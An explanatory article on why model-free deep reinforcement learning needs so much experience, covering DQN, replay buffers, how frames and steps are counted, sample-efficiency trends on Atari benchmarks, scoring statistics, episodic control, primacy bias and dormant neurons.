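# Why model-free deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience, and how parallel actors cope with it

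## Reinforcement learning without a model, and how experience is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying it, without being shown the right actions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network with many layers. In 2013, researchers at DeepMind trained such a network to play Atari video games from the screen image, and the approach has since spread to robotics, board games and the training of language models.

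The best-known weakness of model-free deep reinforcement learning is how much practice it needs. People can learn an Atari game in minutes, but Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* that some of the best model-free algorithms needed tens or hundreds of millions of time steps, or several weeks of play in real time. Judging that comparison requires knowing what a time step is and what these algorithms do with one.

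### One game, step by step

In the Atari 2600 game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A program can play Breakout and dozens of other Atari games through software called the Arcade Learning Environment. The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose its next move. Here it is the last four screen images, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. An *action* is a joystick move, such as left or right. The *reward* is the change in the score, so it is zero at most moments and positive when the ball breaks a brick. An *episode* is one game, usually from the opening screen to the loss of the last life.

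What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), the paper that made the approach famous, set γ to 0.99. A reward 100 steps ahead then counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. On Atari, where the agent usually chooses an action 15 times a second, 500 steps is only about 33 seconds of play.

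A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *value* V(s) of a state is the return to expect from that state under a given policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. In Breakout these numbers are fairly easy to interpret, because Mnih and colleagues capped every positive reward at 1 during training. Their network estimated the value at about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, at about 21 when the ball was about to break through to the top of the wall, and above 23 once the ball was through and could bounce around, knocking out bricks by itself. A value function is useful because it lets an agent credit a good position before the points arrive, as the rising estimates did here.

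### Learning values and learning a policy

If the agent knew Q for the best possible policy, playing well would be simple: pick the action with the highest Q. Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. After each step the agent has a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and it corrects one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace by". The step size η (eta) sets how far each update moves the estimate. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest value the table currently holds for any action a′ in the next state s′. The target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), and the expression in brackets is the difference between the target and the old estimate.

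Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with three squares in a column, a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom, a discount factor γ = 0.9, a learning rate η = 1, and a table of action values that starts at zero. In the first episode, the agent eventually steps off the bottom square, and only the entry for moving down from that square changes, to 1. The middle square's entry for moving down becomes 0.9 in the second episode, and the top square's becomes 0.81 in the third. The reward's effect therefore spreads back only one square per successful episode. It spreads farther per episode when the targets add up several observed rewards before using an estimate.

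*Bootstrapping* means using one estimate as part of the target for another. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes such methods as updating "without waiting for a final outcome". The alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits until the episode ends and uses the actual return. A bootstrapping method can learn from every step as it happens, but any error in the next state's estimate passes into the current state's estimate.

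Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself. In the basic version, after an episode, the program makes this change for each action taken:

θ ← θ + α (Rₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here θ (theta) is all the weights of the policy network, α (alpha) is the step size, Rₜ is the return that followed action aₜ, and b(sₜ) is a baseline, an estimate of the usual return from that state. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the weights to make aₜ more likely. The update makes an action more probable if the return that followed it was higher than the baseline, and less probable if it was lower.

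The return after one paddle move in Breakout is a noisy measure of that move because it also depends on every later one. A good action often gets a low return because of a later mistake. Murphy notes that the estimate can have a very high variance, which can slow learning. A common remedy is to learn V(s) and use it as the baseline, which gives the *actor-critic* methods. The "actor" in that name is the policy, but work on parallel training mostly uses the word for a process that plays the game and records experience.

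### Model-free and off-policy

Neither of these rules involves predicting the next screen. Q-learning uses the next state s′ only after it has occurred. Such methods are called *model-free* because the agent learns values or a policy directly, without learning to predict what the environment will do. A *model-based* method learns such a predictor and then plans or practises with it. SimPLe, a model-based method that Kaiser and colleagues built for Atari, learns to predict the next frame and reward and then trains its policy inside the predicted game.

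The term "model-free" causes some confusion, since an Atari agent nearly always plays in an emulator, which is a very good model of the console. But a model-free agent cannot use the emulator to look ahead. It plays as it would on a real console, and every frame counts as experience.

Methods also differ in which policy may generate their data. The *behaviour policy* chooses the actions, and the *target policy* is the one that the update evaluates or improves. Learning is *on-policy* when the two are the same and *off-policy* when they may differ. Q-learning is off-policy because the max in its target assumes that the agent takes the best-looking action at the next step, whatever it actually does. SARSA, a close relative, is on-policy because it uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns about the policy in use, including its random experiments. The basic policy gradient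 is also on-policy, because its average is correct only if the current policy chose the actions.

This strongly affects how much new experience a learner must collect. An off-policy learner can train again on old games, or on games played by a different policy. An on-policy learner has to discard its data soon after using it, or else correct for the difference between the policy that produced the data and the current one.

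### The deep Q-network

A table of Q values is hopeless for Atari, because almost every screen is new. The deep Q-network, or DQN, puts a neural network in the table's place. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it on seven games, and the 2015 paper extended it to 49, with the same architecture and settings for all of them. In the later version the program shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks four of these images. They pass through three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns wherever they occur in the picture, and then a layer of 512 units. The output is one number for each action, the estimated Q. Training reduces the average of this squared gap:

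[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

It is the bracketed term from the Q-learning update, with network weights θ in place of the table and an older set of weights θ⁻ in the target.

Q-learning with a neural network can be unstable. Murphy notes that the combination of function approximation (such as a neural network), bootstrapping and off-policy learning is known as the "deadly triad". In a classic example with seven states, the weights grow without bound even though every reward is zero and the approximator could represent the right answer exactly. DQN combines all three elements of the triad, and two of its components are there largely to keep it stable.

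The *replay buffer* stores the last million transitions (s, a, r, s′), and each update draws 32 of them at random. Successive moments of a game look much alike, so drawing at random gives the network a more varied batch. A single transition can also be used in many updates, and the replay ratio sets how many. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a short account of the 2015 work, reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

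The other is the *target network*, the older copy θ⁻, which the program refreshes only after a fixed number of updates. An update that raises Q for one state often raises Q for the next state as well. Without the older copy, the target would then rise with the estimate, which can keep the estimate from settling.

DQN explores with the *epsilon-greedy* rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q. In the 2015 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps and stayed there.

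### Frames, steps and episodes

Episodes are a poor unit for measuring experience. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) observes that episodes differ in length from game to game, and that in many games they get longer as the agent improves. A fixed number of episodes therefore gives more data to agents that learn early. The paper recommends counting frames instead, including the ones the agent skips.

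A *frame* is one image of the game, and the console produces 60 a second. A *step* is one decision by the agent. Most Atari agents decide on every fourth frame and repeat the action in between, because running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network. A step therefore lasts four frames, or a fifteenth of a second. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark built on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, uses the same convention.

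| | Steps | Frames | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of play | 54,000 | 216,000 | 1 hour |
| The Atari 100k benchmark, per game | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.85 hours |
| A million frames | 250,000 | 1 million | 4.6 hours |
| The customary long training run | 50 million | 200 million | 38.6 days |

At 60 frames per second, 400,000 frames take 6,667 seconds, or about 1.9 hours, and 200 million frames take 3.33 million seconds, or about 39 days of continuous play. Atari 100k allows an agent 100,000 steps (400,000 frames) on each of 26 games, which is one five-hundredth of the 200-million-frame run.

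Papers use these terms inconsistently. Mnih and colleagues (2015) report training for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play, but 50 million frames at 60 a second is only 9.6 days. The figures agree if "frame" there means a decision, and Machado and colleagues do give the run as 200 million frames. In simulated robot control, the reported count can instead be larger than the number of decisions. In *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), 200,000 "environment steps" are 100,000 decisions, since each action lasts for two steps. Comparisons between papers can therefore be off by a factor of two or four even if nobody has made a mistake.

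### Scoring against a person

Scores differ wildly between games, so researchers rescale them. The *human-normalised score* is

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

with the result in per cent. If random play earns 2 points, the human 32 and the agent 17, the agent is at 50%. By this measure DQN passed 75% on 29 of its 49 games.

The 100% mark represents a decent player and is far from the limit of human skill. In the 2015 paper, it came from a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours, roughly the Atari 100k budget, and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each with the sound off. The measure also counts only points. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop while ignoring what people would consider the aim of the game.

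### Experience, time and computation

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. *Wall-clock time* is how much real time training takes. *Computation* is the total work the processors do to run the simulators and the networks. People conflate these three measures when they call an algorithm "fast" or "efficient".

Suppose an agent needs 200 million frames of a game that runs at normal speed. One simulator takes 38.6 days to supply them. A thousand simulators running at once take 56 minutes. The agent has still used 200 million frames, so its sample efficiency is exactly what it was. Nor has the computation fallen, since a thousand simulators working for an hour do about as much as one working for a thousand hours. (All this assumes that the network's updates keep pace, and that frames gathered side by side teach as much as frames gathered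 one after another. Neither comes for free.)

Real comparisons also show that a less sample-efficient algorithm can train faster. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) timed PPO, an on-policy policy-gradient method, against SAC, which is off-policy, and TD-MPC2, which is model-based. PPO was less sample-efficient but often reached strong performance sooner, because it collected experience from 2,048 environments in parallel. SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their default configurations, so the result reflects customary set-ups more than the algorithms themselves.

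Using less experience can also require more computation. SimPLe used about 100,000 interactions with the real game, but its policy practised for another 15.2 million steps inside the learned model, or about 150 for every real one. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model-free method, MR.Q, and a model-based one, Newt, for the same 10 million environment steps. MR.Q reached high returns in significantly less wall-clock time, because Newt also had to train its model and generate imagined play.

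*FlashSAC* (2026) splits clock time into the time spent interacting with the environment and the time spent running and updating the networks. Adding simulators shortens only the interaction. If simulation takes ninety hours and the networks take ten, no number of simulators will bring the total below ten hours. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) cautions that clock time can also vary massively with the hardware and the software framework, which makes it hard to compare between laboratories. A count of frames is the same on any machine, as long as it is clear what a frame is.

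## How much experience the agents have needed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) measures the experience needed using the learning curve of Rainbow, a 2017 agent that adds six improvements to DQN. The curve shows the median human-normalised score over 57 Atari games, with a separate agent trained on each game. It passes 100% at about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play. The previous record holder, Distributional DQN, had needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN did not reach 100% in 200 million.

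Irpan thought model-free learning needs so much experience because it is too general to make much use of what people already know about a problem, so it has to learn things a programmer could have written in. He noted that even tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control, took between 100,000 and 10 million steps, although the agent usually receives joint positions and velocities and has no images to interpret. He acknowledged that people can ignore sample efficiency where experience is easy to generate, as in games, but he thought most real-world settings were not like that.

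His numbers are now out of date. *Agent57*, by Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), presented the first agent to pass the human reference on all 57 games, which took 78 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, by Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), introduced MEME, an agent that did so in 390 million. Other researchers have limited their agents to the two hours of experience allowed in Atari 100k. BBF, the agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), came close to a human median there, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed it in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent called Wayfarer for the customary 200 million frames on ten games where progress has been slow.

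| Agent | Year | Frames per game | Playing time | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (history) | 2015 | 200 million | 39 days | Median below 100%, 57 games |
| Distributional DQN (history) | 2017 | 70 million | 13.5 days | Median of 100%, 57 games |
| Rainbow (history) | 2017 | 18 million | 83 hours | Median of 100%, 57 games |
| Agent57 (history) | 2020 | 78 billion | 41 years | Above 100% on each of 57 games |
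| MEME | 2022 | 390 million | 75 days | Above 100% on each of 57 games |
| BBF | 2023 | 400,000 | 1.9 hours | Median of 92%, 26 games |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 2026 | 400,000 | 1.9 hours | Median of 105%, 26 games |
| Wayfarer | 2026 | 200 million | 39 days | Median of 69%, 10 hard games |

Some of the fall in the table from 83 hours to under two is real, but the medians cover different sets of games, and the bottom row shows how much the choice of games matters.

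### A fixed budget or a fixed score

Kapturowski and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring how well an agent learns. One can fix the amount of experience and compare scores, as Atari 100k does, or fix a score and compare the experience needed to reach it, as Irpan did. An agent can rank differently on the two measures. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) gives the example of LASER, a 2019 agent with an unusually straight learning curve. It scored very well at 200 million frames but reached lower scores no faster than its rivals.

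Even within a fixed budget, the ranking depends on the summary. After 200 million frames per game, Kapturowski and colleagues compared MEME with MuZero, which plans with a learned model, and with Muesli, a related agent:

| 57 games, 200 million frames each | MEME | Muesli | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 848% | 1,077% | 1,006% |
| Mean score | 3,305% | 2,523% | 2,856% |
| 5th percentile | 100% | 15% | 28% |
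| Games above the human reference | 54 | 52 | 49 |

Muesli has the best median, and MEME leads on every other measure. MEME needs 390 million frames to pass the human reference on every game, and Agent57 needs 78 billion. After 20 billion frames, MuZero had passed the reference on only 51 games, yet its median was 2,041%, higher than Agent57's after 90 billion frames or MEME's after one billion. MuZero played most games very well but failed at a few. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that it scored 27,469% on Beam Rider and no better than random play on Venture.

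Dorner prefers to fix a target score and compare how many frames agents need to reach it, because "half as many frames" is often easier to interpret than "twice the score". That seems right for measuring how much experience an agent needs, though the method gives no result for an agent that never reaches the target.

### How fast sample efficiency improved

Dorner defined sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of frames an agent needs to reach a given score. He read S for each agent from published learning curves, using DQN's median score over 57 games as the target. He then fitted an exponential curve to the best efficiency achieved by each publication date, and found that efficiency doubled about every 11 months. The doubling time ranged from 10 to 18 months when he used the scores of other early agents as the target. In simulated robot control, it was 5 to 24 months for agents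 that receive joint positions and velocities, and 4 to 9 months for agents that learn from images.

Over the same period, the most ambitious projects went from using 200 million frames per game to 90 billion in about five years. Training time fell anyway. DQN took 9.5 days to process its 200 million frames. Ape-X, a 2018 agent that ran on hundreds of processor cores, processed 22.8 billion (12 years of play) in five days, and MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours. Dorner also found that the best median score doubled every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, but every 23 months at 200 million frames. He concluded that roughly half of the progress in Atari scores came from using more experience.

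Dorner acknowledges that these doubling times are uncertain. He had to rely on other researchers' curves and could not retune the older agents for sample efficiency, which was not a goal when they were developed. When Rainbow was retuned, mainly to update more frequently, it became more than ten times as sample-efficient at small budgets, so part of the trend may only show that researchers had started to prioritize efficiency. Progress was also uneven, and the record on the full set of games had stood since 2018. Naively extending one of the robot-control trends would predict that an agent could learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

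Agent57 needed 78 billion frames in 2020, and MEME needed 390 million in 2022. That is a 200-fold gain, or roughly a doubling in efficiency every three to four months, but it compares each agent's slowest game. On the median game the gain was 35-fold, a doubling about every five months, and on Road Runner it was only ninefold. Agent57 was also a wasteful starting point, because it was built for generality with little regard for how many frames it used.

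At the two-hour budget, most of the gain had come by 2023. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the median score rises from 19% for DER, the retuned Rainbow of 2019, to 92% for BBF in 2023 and 105% for their own agent in 2026. Newer methods do not always score higher. The Q-learning method in *NASDAQ* (2026) has a mean score of 93% on Atari 100k, compared with about 225% for BBF.

### How strong is the human reference?

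All these percentages are relative to a games tester whose score counts as 100%. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) put the world records for 58 games on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. When they set the world record as 100% instead, Rainbow-IQN, their improved version of Rainbow, had a median score of 3.1% and beat the record on four games.

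Scores also depend on the rules of play. Rainbow's published median was 4.2% on a scale where the records are 100%. It fell to 2.6% when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained the agent under the stricter rules that Machado and colleagues had recommended. Under these rules, the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, the agent gets no signal when it loses a life, and it must choose among all 18 joystick actions. The drop was nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow when both play by the same rules. Time limits can also distort scores. In Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, which was five minutes in some papers and thirty in others.

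The reference is also uneven between games. In Breakout the tester scored about 30 points, and BBF scores 371 after two hours, which is nearly 1,300%. In Skiing the tester got about 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score. So 100% is a modest result in Breakout but a nearly perfect one in Skiing, the last game where Agent57 passed it.

The tester is still a reasonable yardstick for sample efficiency, since record holders have presumably practised for far longer than the tester's two hours. World records are better for judging whether an agent's play is "superhuman".

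### What Atari 100k leaves out

The 26 games of Atari 100k are, in the description of Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, games that do not require advanced exploration or memory. There is a practical reason for the choice, since an agent that never finds a reward in two hours produces a score of zero and little else. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a tight budget gives researchers an incentive to work on the games where exploration is easier. (The filter is not perfect. Freeway is among the 26, and it is also one of the ten games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues grouped as especially challenging.)

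The missing games require much more experience. Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, about 2.6 years of play, but needed another 73 billion for the last six. More recently, Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on those ten challenging games. With 500 times the experience of Atari 100k, it reached a median of 69% and a mean of 54%, and neither it nor the agents they compared it with managed a positive score in Pitfall!. "Human level in two hours" therefore fairly describes the typical game among the 26, but it would be badly wrong for Pitfall!.

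### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Even on the 26 games, the choice of average can decide which agent ranks first. A few very high scores can inflate the mean, and Breakout alone supplies about a fifth of BBF's. The median is too insensitive, because an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the *interquartile mean*, or IQM, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs of each of the 26 games, the IQM is the average of roughly the middle 65 of 130 scores.

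"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also examined how much reported scores depend on luck. The researchers trained five Atari 100k agents 100 times each, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a paper with the usual three to ten runs might have reported. The median scores varied so much between samples that a reliable median would need 50 to 100 runs. DER probably outperforms OTR, another retuned version of Rainbow, although the published medians ranked OTR higher. CURL had looked better than DER largely because its reported score was the best one seen during training, while DER's was measured at the end. When both were scored CURL's way, DER was far ahead.

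Whether BBF or Chen and colleagues' newer agent ranks higher depends on the summary statistic. BBF has a clearly higher mean, 225% to 180%, but a lower median, 92% to 105%, and a lower IQM, 104.5% to 107.0%. *MINT* (2026) puts the 95% interval for BBF's IQM at 99.9% to 107.0%, so the newer agent's lead on the IQM could easily be due to chance.

BBF's score also depends on computation. When Feigenbaum and colleagues ran it with two updates per step instead of its usual eight, its IQM was 84%. Averaging five such networks raised the IQM to 96%, which used about eight times the computation but no extra game experience.

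The IQM also has a weakness, because it discards the lowest quarter of scores, where the failures are. An agent that learned nothing on six of the 26 games could have the same IQM as one that merely did badly on them. The capped mean in Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues' paper is a better measure of generality. It counts every score above 100% as 100%, so a very high score in Breakout cannot offset a failure elsewhere.

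### Where experience is expensive

Atari games can be simulated very quickly, but commercial games can be much slower. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, trained a goalkeeper for EA SPORTS FC 25, which they could run at only three times its normal frame rate. Their agent overtook the game's built-in goalkeeper in less than a day, while a standard version of the same algorithm (SAC) took four days to match the built-in goalkeeper. The main training run lasted 600,000 steps, but that count slightly understates the experience used, because in the early part of each training phase half of every batch came from recordings of the built-in goalkeeper.

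A robot cannot run faster than real time. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a machine that watches an Atari game through a camera and works the joystick with motors. The game keeps running during the delay of about 165 milliseconds between an image appearing and the joystick responding, which excludes the time the network takes to compute an action. A relative of DQN learned directly on the machine, at 30 frames a second, on six games with four or five runs each. The runs took about 145 hours in total, so each lasted five or six hours, roughly three times the Atari 100k allowance. Javed and colleagues measured average reward, which does not convert into human-normalised scores.

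Each machine costs under $1,000 to build. A hundred of them would cost up to $100,000 and could collect the usual 200 million frames in a little over nine hours, but they would not be exactly alike. Javed and colleagues found that a policy could play significantly worse when the conditions it was used in differed even slightly from those it learned in.

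## Small updates and how often each sample is used

An agent may need a lot of experience because it learns little from each moment of play, or because it uses each moment too few times. In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) name two causes. A neural network has to learn in small steps, which limits what it learns from each moment, and a generic network starts with very weak assumptions about the task. Work on the replay buffer has mostly tried to use each moment more times, and much of the progress at the two-hour budget has come from this approach.

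### Why the steps are small

A table of action values has a separate entry for each state and action, so a program can correct one without changing the others. Murphy's example with three squares used a learning rate of 1, which sets an entry to its target in a single visit. A network uses the same weights to compute values for every screen, so an update that raises Q for one position in Breakout also changes the estimates for thousands of others, including many that were already about right.

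With large steps, the network would fit the latest batch and lose much of what it had learned before, a problem usually called *catastrophic interference*. Botvinick and colleagues add that small steps also help the network to generalise. But with small steps, one experience, however informative, hardly changes what the agent does. An agent that finds an excellent move by luck must meet it many more times, in play or in the replay buffer, before its estimates reflect how good the move was.

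### How a reward travels back through the values

Bootstrapping adds another delay. Suppose a corridor has N states and gives a single reward of 1 for the last move. The agent walks the whole corridor in each episode, and as it leaves each state, it updates that state's value from its current estimate of the next one. If all values start at zero and the learning rate is 1, the reward moves back one state per episode, as it did in Murphy's example. With N = 100, the reward doesn't affect the first state's value until the 100th episode, even though the first episode contained all the information needed.

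A smaller learning rate makes this much worse. Let Vₖ(i) be the estimate after k episodes for the state that is i moves from the reward, and let V(0) = 1 stand for the reward itself. Ignoring discounting, the update is

Vₖ(i) = (1 − η) Vₖ₋₁(i) + η Vₖ₋₁(i − 1)

The same equation holds for the probability of getting at least i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. So the estimate for the first state reaches half its true value after about N/η episodes, which is the delay from the number of states, N, multiplied by the delay from the small learning rate, 1/η. For 100 states and a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 1,000 episodes.

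A real agent will not follow this schedule exactly. When a network raises the value of one screen, it usually raises the values of neighbouring screens too, which can spread a reward faster than a table would. Replay also lets the agent repeat an update without walking the corridor again, but the order of the updates then matters a great deal. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neural Episodic Control* that one-step updates are fairly efficient if they run backwards from the reward, but that DQN draws its transitions at random. With a learning rate of 1 and a buffer holding just one run of the 100-state corridor, 100 updates in reverse order would bring the reward to the start. Random draws would need about 10,000 updates, because each step back requires drawing one particular transition out of the 100.

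The target network slows learning further. Since the targets come from an older copy of the weights, bootstrapping can carry a reward back only one step each time that copy is refreshed. If the program refreshes it every 10,000 updates, a reward 100 steps away takes about a million updates to affect the value of the starting state, however often the buffer supplies the right transitions.

A *multi-step return* shortens the chain by adding up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate:

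rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a)

With n = 10, the reward's effect moves back ten states per episode and reaches the start of the corridor in the tenth episode, while with n = 100 it gets there in the first. But a sum of many rewards is noisier than a single reward. The sum also depends on what the agent did during those n steps, including its random moves and the mistakes of older policies. A large n therefore produces estimates quickly, but they reflect how well the agent played in the past.

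The effect of this delay is less clear on Atari than in the corridor. Pritzel and colleagues compared DQN with Q*(λ) and Retrace(λ), two methods that blend longer returns into DQN's target. After 10 million frames, the median scores over 57 games were 16% for DQN, 13% for Q*(λ) and 17% for Retrace, so faster propagation barely helped on the typical game. The means separated later, reaching 274% for Retrace and 95% for DQN after 20 million frames. *Bigger, Better, Faster* also cites two studies in which removing multi-step returns from Rainbow caused a large drop in performance. Faster propagation seems to help a lot on some games but not much on others.

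### Reading outcomes from memory

If small steps are the problem, an agent might do better by storing what happened and looking it up. This approach is called *episodic control*, and its best-known version for Atari is Neural Episodic Control (NEC). A convolutional network turns the screen into a short list of numbers, called a key. For each joystick action, NEC keeps a memory of up to 500,000 keys, each paired with an estimate of the return that followed. To estimate an action's value in a new state, NEC finds the 50 nearest keys in that action's memory and takes a weighted average of their stored estimates. The weight for a key at distance d is proportional to 1/(d² + 0.001), so close matches dominate.

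The stored returns use n = 100 steps, almost seven seconds of play. When the agent meets exactly the same key again, NEC corrects the stored value with a high learning rate, as a tabular method would. The network that produces the keys still learns by small gradient steps, but a good outcome can affect the next decision long before those steps have much effect.

The early gains were large. These are the median human-normalised scores over 57 games. Prioritised Replay is a version of DQN that replays surprising transitions more often. MFEC is an earlier episodic control method that computes its keys using a fixed random projection of the screen.

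| Frames | DQN | Prioritised Replay | MFEC | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

Pritzel and colleagues conclude that NEC needs about a tenth of the experience of earlier data-efficient agents. That is roughly true early in training, but NEC needs closer to a fifth of the experience to match Prioritised Replay's score at 20 million frames, and at 40 million frames (185 hours of play) Prioritised Replay is ahead. By mean score, NEC had already lost its lead at 20 million frames, and at 40 million even plain DQN scored slightly higher, with 151% to NEC's 145%.

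NEC differed from DQN in more than its memory. It also used much longer returns and did not need to cap rewards at 1. The cap hides the difference between small and large rewards, which matters in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a vulnerable enemy is worth far more than eating a dot. But removing the cap cannot fully explain NEC's faster learning, because NEC also learned much faster in Pong and Boxing, where no reward exceeds 1. Both methods made one gradient update every four steps, so NEC's advantage did not come from training more on its data.

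*Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) attributes the fading lead to poor generalisation in methods based on tables of memories. A lookup works when the current state resembles one in memory, and an improving agent keeps reaching states that have no close match. The long returns may also have held NEC back, since they measure what the agent achieved more than what the best policy could achieve.

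Botvinick and colleagues note that the fast lookup depends on slow learning, because the network has to learn which screens count as similar. The results for MFEC and NEC support this, since the gap between them grew from 4 points at a million frames to 21 at 40 million, as NEC's keys improved and MFEC's stayed fixed. So small updates explain some of the early slowness, but adding a memory does not remove the need for them.

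### Using each sample more often

The *replay ratio* is the number of gradient updates per environment step (papers on robot control often call it the update-to-data ratio). DQN makes one update every four steps, a replay ratio of 0.25. Each update samples 32 transitions, so a transition is used about eight times on average before it leaves the buffer. With the same batch size, a replay ratio of 8 would raise that average to about 256.

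Eight uses of each sample is not many if each use can change the weights only slightly. A rival explanation for why these agents need so much experience is that they collect enough but train on it too little. DER, the data-efficient version of Rainbow, raised the replay ratio from 0.25 to 1. But when Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN for 10 million frames at ratios from 0.25 to 2, its performance collapsed at the higher ratios.

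### Primacy bias and resets

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents suffer from *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early data in a way that damages later learning. Replay could cause this because it uses early data more often. If an agent keeps every transition and samples them evenly over a run of T steps, it draws the transition from step i a number of times proportional, on average, to ln(T/i). In a run of 100,000 steps, the agent uses a transition from step 1,000 almost seven times as often as one from step 50,000, even though it played much worse at step 1,000.

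Their first experiment deliberately exaggerated the effect. They trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of robot-control problems. After collecting 100 transitions, one copy of the agent made 100,000 updates on them before continuing with normal training. It had still not recovered after nearly a million new transitions.

A second experiment tested whether bad data caused the agent's failure. SAC performed poorly on the same task with nine updates per step. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent with the same settings, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data was therefore good enough, but the original network had lost the ability to learn from it. Researchers now call that ability *plasticity*.

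The proposed remedy is to reinitialise the last layers of the network, or the whole network, from time to time while keeping the replay buffer. The score drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, because the new weights can train on everything the agent has collected. Emptying the buffer as well is very harmful.

| Agent | Benchmark | IQM without resets | IQM with resets |
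|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari 100k | 38.0% | 47.8% |
| SAC | Control Suite, from joint positions and velocities | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Control Suite, from images | 569 | 762 |

SPR builds on Rainbow and also trains its network to predict its own future representations. Control Suite scores run up to 1,000. Each figure uses the best replay ratio and return length for that method. Resets helped more at higher replay ratios, improving SPR by over 40% at four updates per step and SAC by over 100% at 32. They also helped more with longer returns. For SPR, the benefit rose from nothing at n = 3 to as much as 40% at n = 20, which fits the idea that noisy targets are easier to overfit. Resets didn't help on easy tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

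In at least one of their failures, the agent had found the reward but could not learn from it. It had to balance a pole and was rewarded only for success. The agent made no progress, which looked like an exploration problem, but about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. Resets fixed this failure too.

### Dormant neurons

To find out what was going wrong, Sokar and colleagues scored each neuron by its average activation divided by the average for its layer, and called it *dormant* if the score was at or below a small threshold. In DQN the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and it rose faster at higher replay ratios. Dormant neurons nearly always stayed dormant. Removing them made no difference to the agent's game score, so the agent was playing with a smaller network than it appeared to have.

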